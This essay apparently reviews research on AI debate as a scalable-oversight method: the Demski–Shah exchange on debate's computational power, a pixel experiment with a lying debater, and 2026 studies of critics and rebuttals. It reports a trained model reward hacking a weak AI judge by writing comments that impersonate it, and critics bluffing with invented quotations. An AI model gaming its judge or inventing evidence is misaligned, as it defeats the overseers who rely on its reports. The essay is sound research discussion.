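The alignment researcher Abram Demski questions whether long debates give a human judge the power of PSPACE. In the post *Debate Minus Factored Cognition*, Demski starts from Stuart Armstrong's conjecture that if an outcome is terrible by human standards, someone could explain to a human why. Demski extends this conjecture to arguments, so that every bad argument has a rebuttal that someone can state, and so does every bad rebuttal.

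In one of Demski's examples, a person asks how to spend $100. One AI suggests a kitten. The other replies that the person may have to move to a flat that doesn't allow pets, and suggests buying doughnuts for colleagues instead. The first answers that a friend would take the kitten and that the colleagues are too health-conscious to eat many doughnuts. The second concedes. After each statement, the judge decides whether it defeats the previous one, assuming nobody will rebut it. An AI gains one point for a successful rebuttal and its opponent loses two, which is meant to make conceding better than defending a bad argument.

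Here the extra turns correct the judge's mistakes but don't enable the judge to answer harder questions. Demski imagines a person who has to check the length of a delivery route but approves any route that an AI describes as "democratic" or "peaceful". A single statement could then win by manipulation, even though checking the route is easy. If later statements expose the manipulation, the judge can check a proposed answer, as a careful judge would have done at the start, and so has the power of NP.

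For debate to go beyond NP, the judge has to accept claims about huge calculations unless someone challenges them. Demski finds this strange for someone who is supposed to assess each claim on its merits. Demski does not rule out that debate could reach PSPACE, but finds the argument for NP more natural.

Rohin Shah, who works on debate at Google DeepMind, replied that debate needs a weaker form of *factored cognition*, the idea that people can answer hard questions by breaking them into easier ones. It is enough that a right way to divide the question exists, that the debaters can find it even if the judge can't, and that the judge can verify each small answer and each step that combines them. Shah argued that Demski's assumption about rebuttals would itself provide such a division, if the judge could trust the debaters to find the best rebuttal.

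Demski objected that exposing manipulative arguments is different from recognising arguments that divide correctly into smaller ones. An argument can have a deep flaw that no single statement can show. Demski wrote that assuming one statement is always enough would be like assuming that PSPACE equals NP. Shah conceded that Demski's assumption doesn't seem to imply factored cognition. Shah said the comparison with PSPACE was a way to estimate how much debate could amplify a judge's abilities, not proof that debate would be safe in messy situations.

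Demski also made a concession about the scoring rule. Shah had pointed out that the judge can't tell honest play from dishonest play if every argument, honest or not, has a convincing reply. No scoring rule can fix that. Honest debaters win reliably if dishonest debaters run out of convincing replies before the debate ends.

In the novel debate, the judge never reads 63 of the chapters and has to accept the undisputed totals. Demski finds this behaviour unnatural, but a program could do the addition and apply the rule, leaving a person to judge only the remaining chapter. Shah's position therefore seems stronger when the rule is mechanical. For pacing, a person would have to judge whether a description of the reader leaves out anything important, so Demski's doubts are harder to answer.

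### The pixel experiment

In Irving and colleagues' 2018 experiment with handwritten digits, two programs revealed pixels to a judge, an image classifier that had learned to recognise digits from a few random pixels. One program always argued for the correct digit. Both programs played almost perfectly. Before each move, a program tried 10,000 continuations of the game, with full access to the judge.

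| Pixels revealed | Judge's accuracy with random pixels | Debate, liar can change its answer | Debate, liar must commit to an answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 48.2% | 59.7% | 85.2% |
| 6 | 59.4% | 74.4% | 88.9% |

Much of the improvement came from making the liar name a digit at the start. Without this commitment, the liar could reveal pixels that fitted several wrong digits and win if the judge chose any of them. The commitment also made judging easier, because the judge had to compare only two digits instead of ten. But the scoring favored the liar, because the experiment tried all nine possible lies for each image and counted a win for the liar if any of them worked.

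The liar succeeded mostly with a few digits, and could especially easily pass off a 5 as an 8 or a 4 as a 9. Irving and colleagues suggest this happened because debaters could reveal only pixels that were part of the digit. An honest debater could have disproved an 8 by revealing an empty pixel where an 8 would have a line, but the rules didn't allow it. As with a missing passage in a novel, the honest side needed a way to show that something was absent.

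A few pixels seldom prove which digit an image contains, so the experiment suggests that well-chosen evidence can help a judge even when it isn't a witness. But the judge was a fixed program, the debaters used no language, and the game lasted at most six moves, so the experiment couldn't show whether people would make reliable leaf judgments in a long debate.

### Recent experiments

A brief search found no debate experiment from 2025 or 2026 that compares flaws with and without short witnesses. Such an experiment could use two versions of the same novel, one with a contradiction between two chapters and one with slightly weaker writing in every chapter. If the theory applies in practice, one criticism should be enough to show the contradiction, and further turns should help mainly in showing the weaker writing.

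The closest results for flaws with short witnesses come from tasks with checkable answers. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *When does debate help a weak judge*, extended their earlier experiments on code and logic puzzles to mathematics. They compared debates that ended after the critic's opening statement with debates that continued with rebuttals. Scores give equal weight to correct and incorrect solutions, and 100 is perfect.

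| Task | Debater and judge | Opening criticism only | With rebuttals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logic | Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 3 Flash | 89.6 | 90.6 |
| Logic | Claude Opus 4.6, Claude Opus 4.5 | 76.1 | 77.3 |
| Mathematics | Qwen3.5-122B, Qwen3.5-35B | 70.9 | 69.0 |
| Mathematics | gpt-oss-120B, gpt-oss-20B | 72.7 | 74.6 |
| Mathematics | Qwen3.5-35B, Qwen3-4B | 62.5 | 57.5 |
| Code | Qwen3.5-122B, Qwen3.5-35B | 84.6 | 83.3 |
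| Code | gpt-oss-120B, gpt-oss-20B | 77.3 | 79.1 |
| Code | Qwen3.5-35B, Qwen3-4B | 75.2 | 73.9 |

Rebuttals again added little, as we would expect if most of these flaws have short witnesses. They raised the score in four cases and lowered it in four, and no increase was larger than two points. But the critic in these debates was free to agree with the solution, and a commenter objected that the method was closer to an assisted grader than to an adversarial debate. The judges also tended to follow the critic when it was wrong, and Elasky and colleagues suspect that much of the judging was rubber-stamping. In their earlier paper, they suggest that debate might expose writing that is inconsistent across sections, but they did not test this.

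An extra turn can help when the judge is weak. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026) trained a model to solve mathematics problems, using a weaker AI judge's verdicts as the reward. Without a critic, the model learned to exploit the judge, for example by writing comments that impersonated it, and its accuracy eventually fell. Training a critic alongside the model largely prevented this. Peak accuracy was 72.6% without the critic and 74.7% with it, compared with 77.3% for a model trained on the correct answers.

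Preliminary experiments with the standard judge showed no benefit from letting the solver answer the critic. Kenton and colleagues then weakened the judge by turning off its step-by-step reasoning and limiting its replies to fewer than 50 words. With this judge, the rebuttal helped, making the solver almost as accurate as it had been with the standard judge and no rebuttal. Against the weakened judge, the critic often bluffed and invented quotations, so the rebuttal may have helped partly by correcting false criticism, as in Demski's account.

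The judge in this experiment had to decide only whether the final answer was correct. A critic could point to a mistaken step, but this was a short witness only against the reasoning, because a flawed solution can still reach the right answer. To be sure of the answer, the judge might have had to solve the problem again. Kenton and colleagues say this removes some of debate's theoretical advantage. They also limited the critic to 150 words, because in early runs without a limit it won almost every debate by writing at length.

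The nearest result on overall quality comes from essay marking. *MADRAG* (2026) describes a system in which one AI model argues for an essay's merits, another challenges specific claims, and a judge gives the scores. Adding a second round of debate sharply reduced the accuracy of the scores, measured by a standard statistic for agreement between markers. When the judge saw only the sceptic's arguments, agreement was close to zero. The system was built to mark essays, not to test whether a weak judge can supervise stronger models, and its debaters did not split a disputed total into smaller ones. Even so, the result suggests that more discussion of a work's overall quality can make a judge less accurate when the extra turns don't narrow the disagreement.
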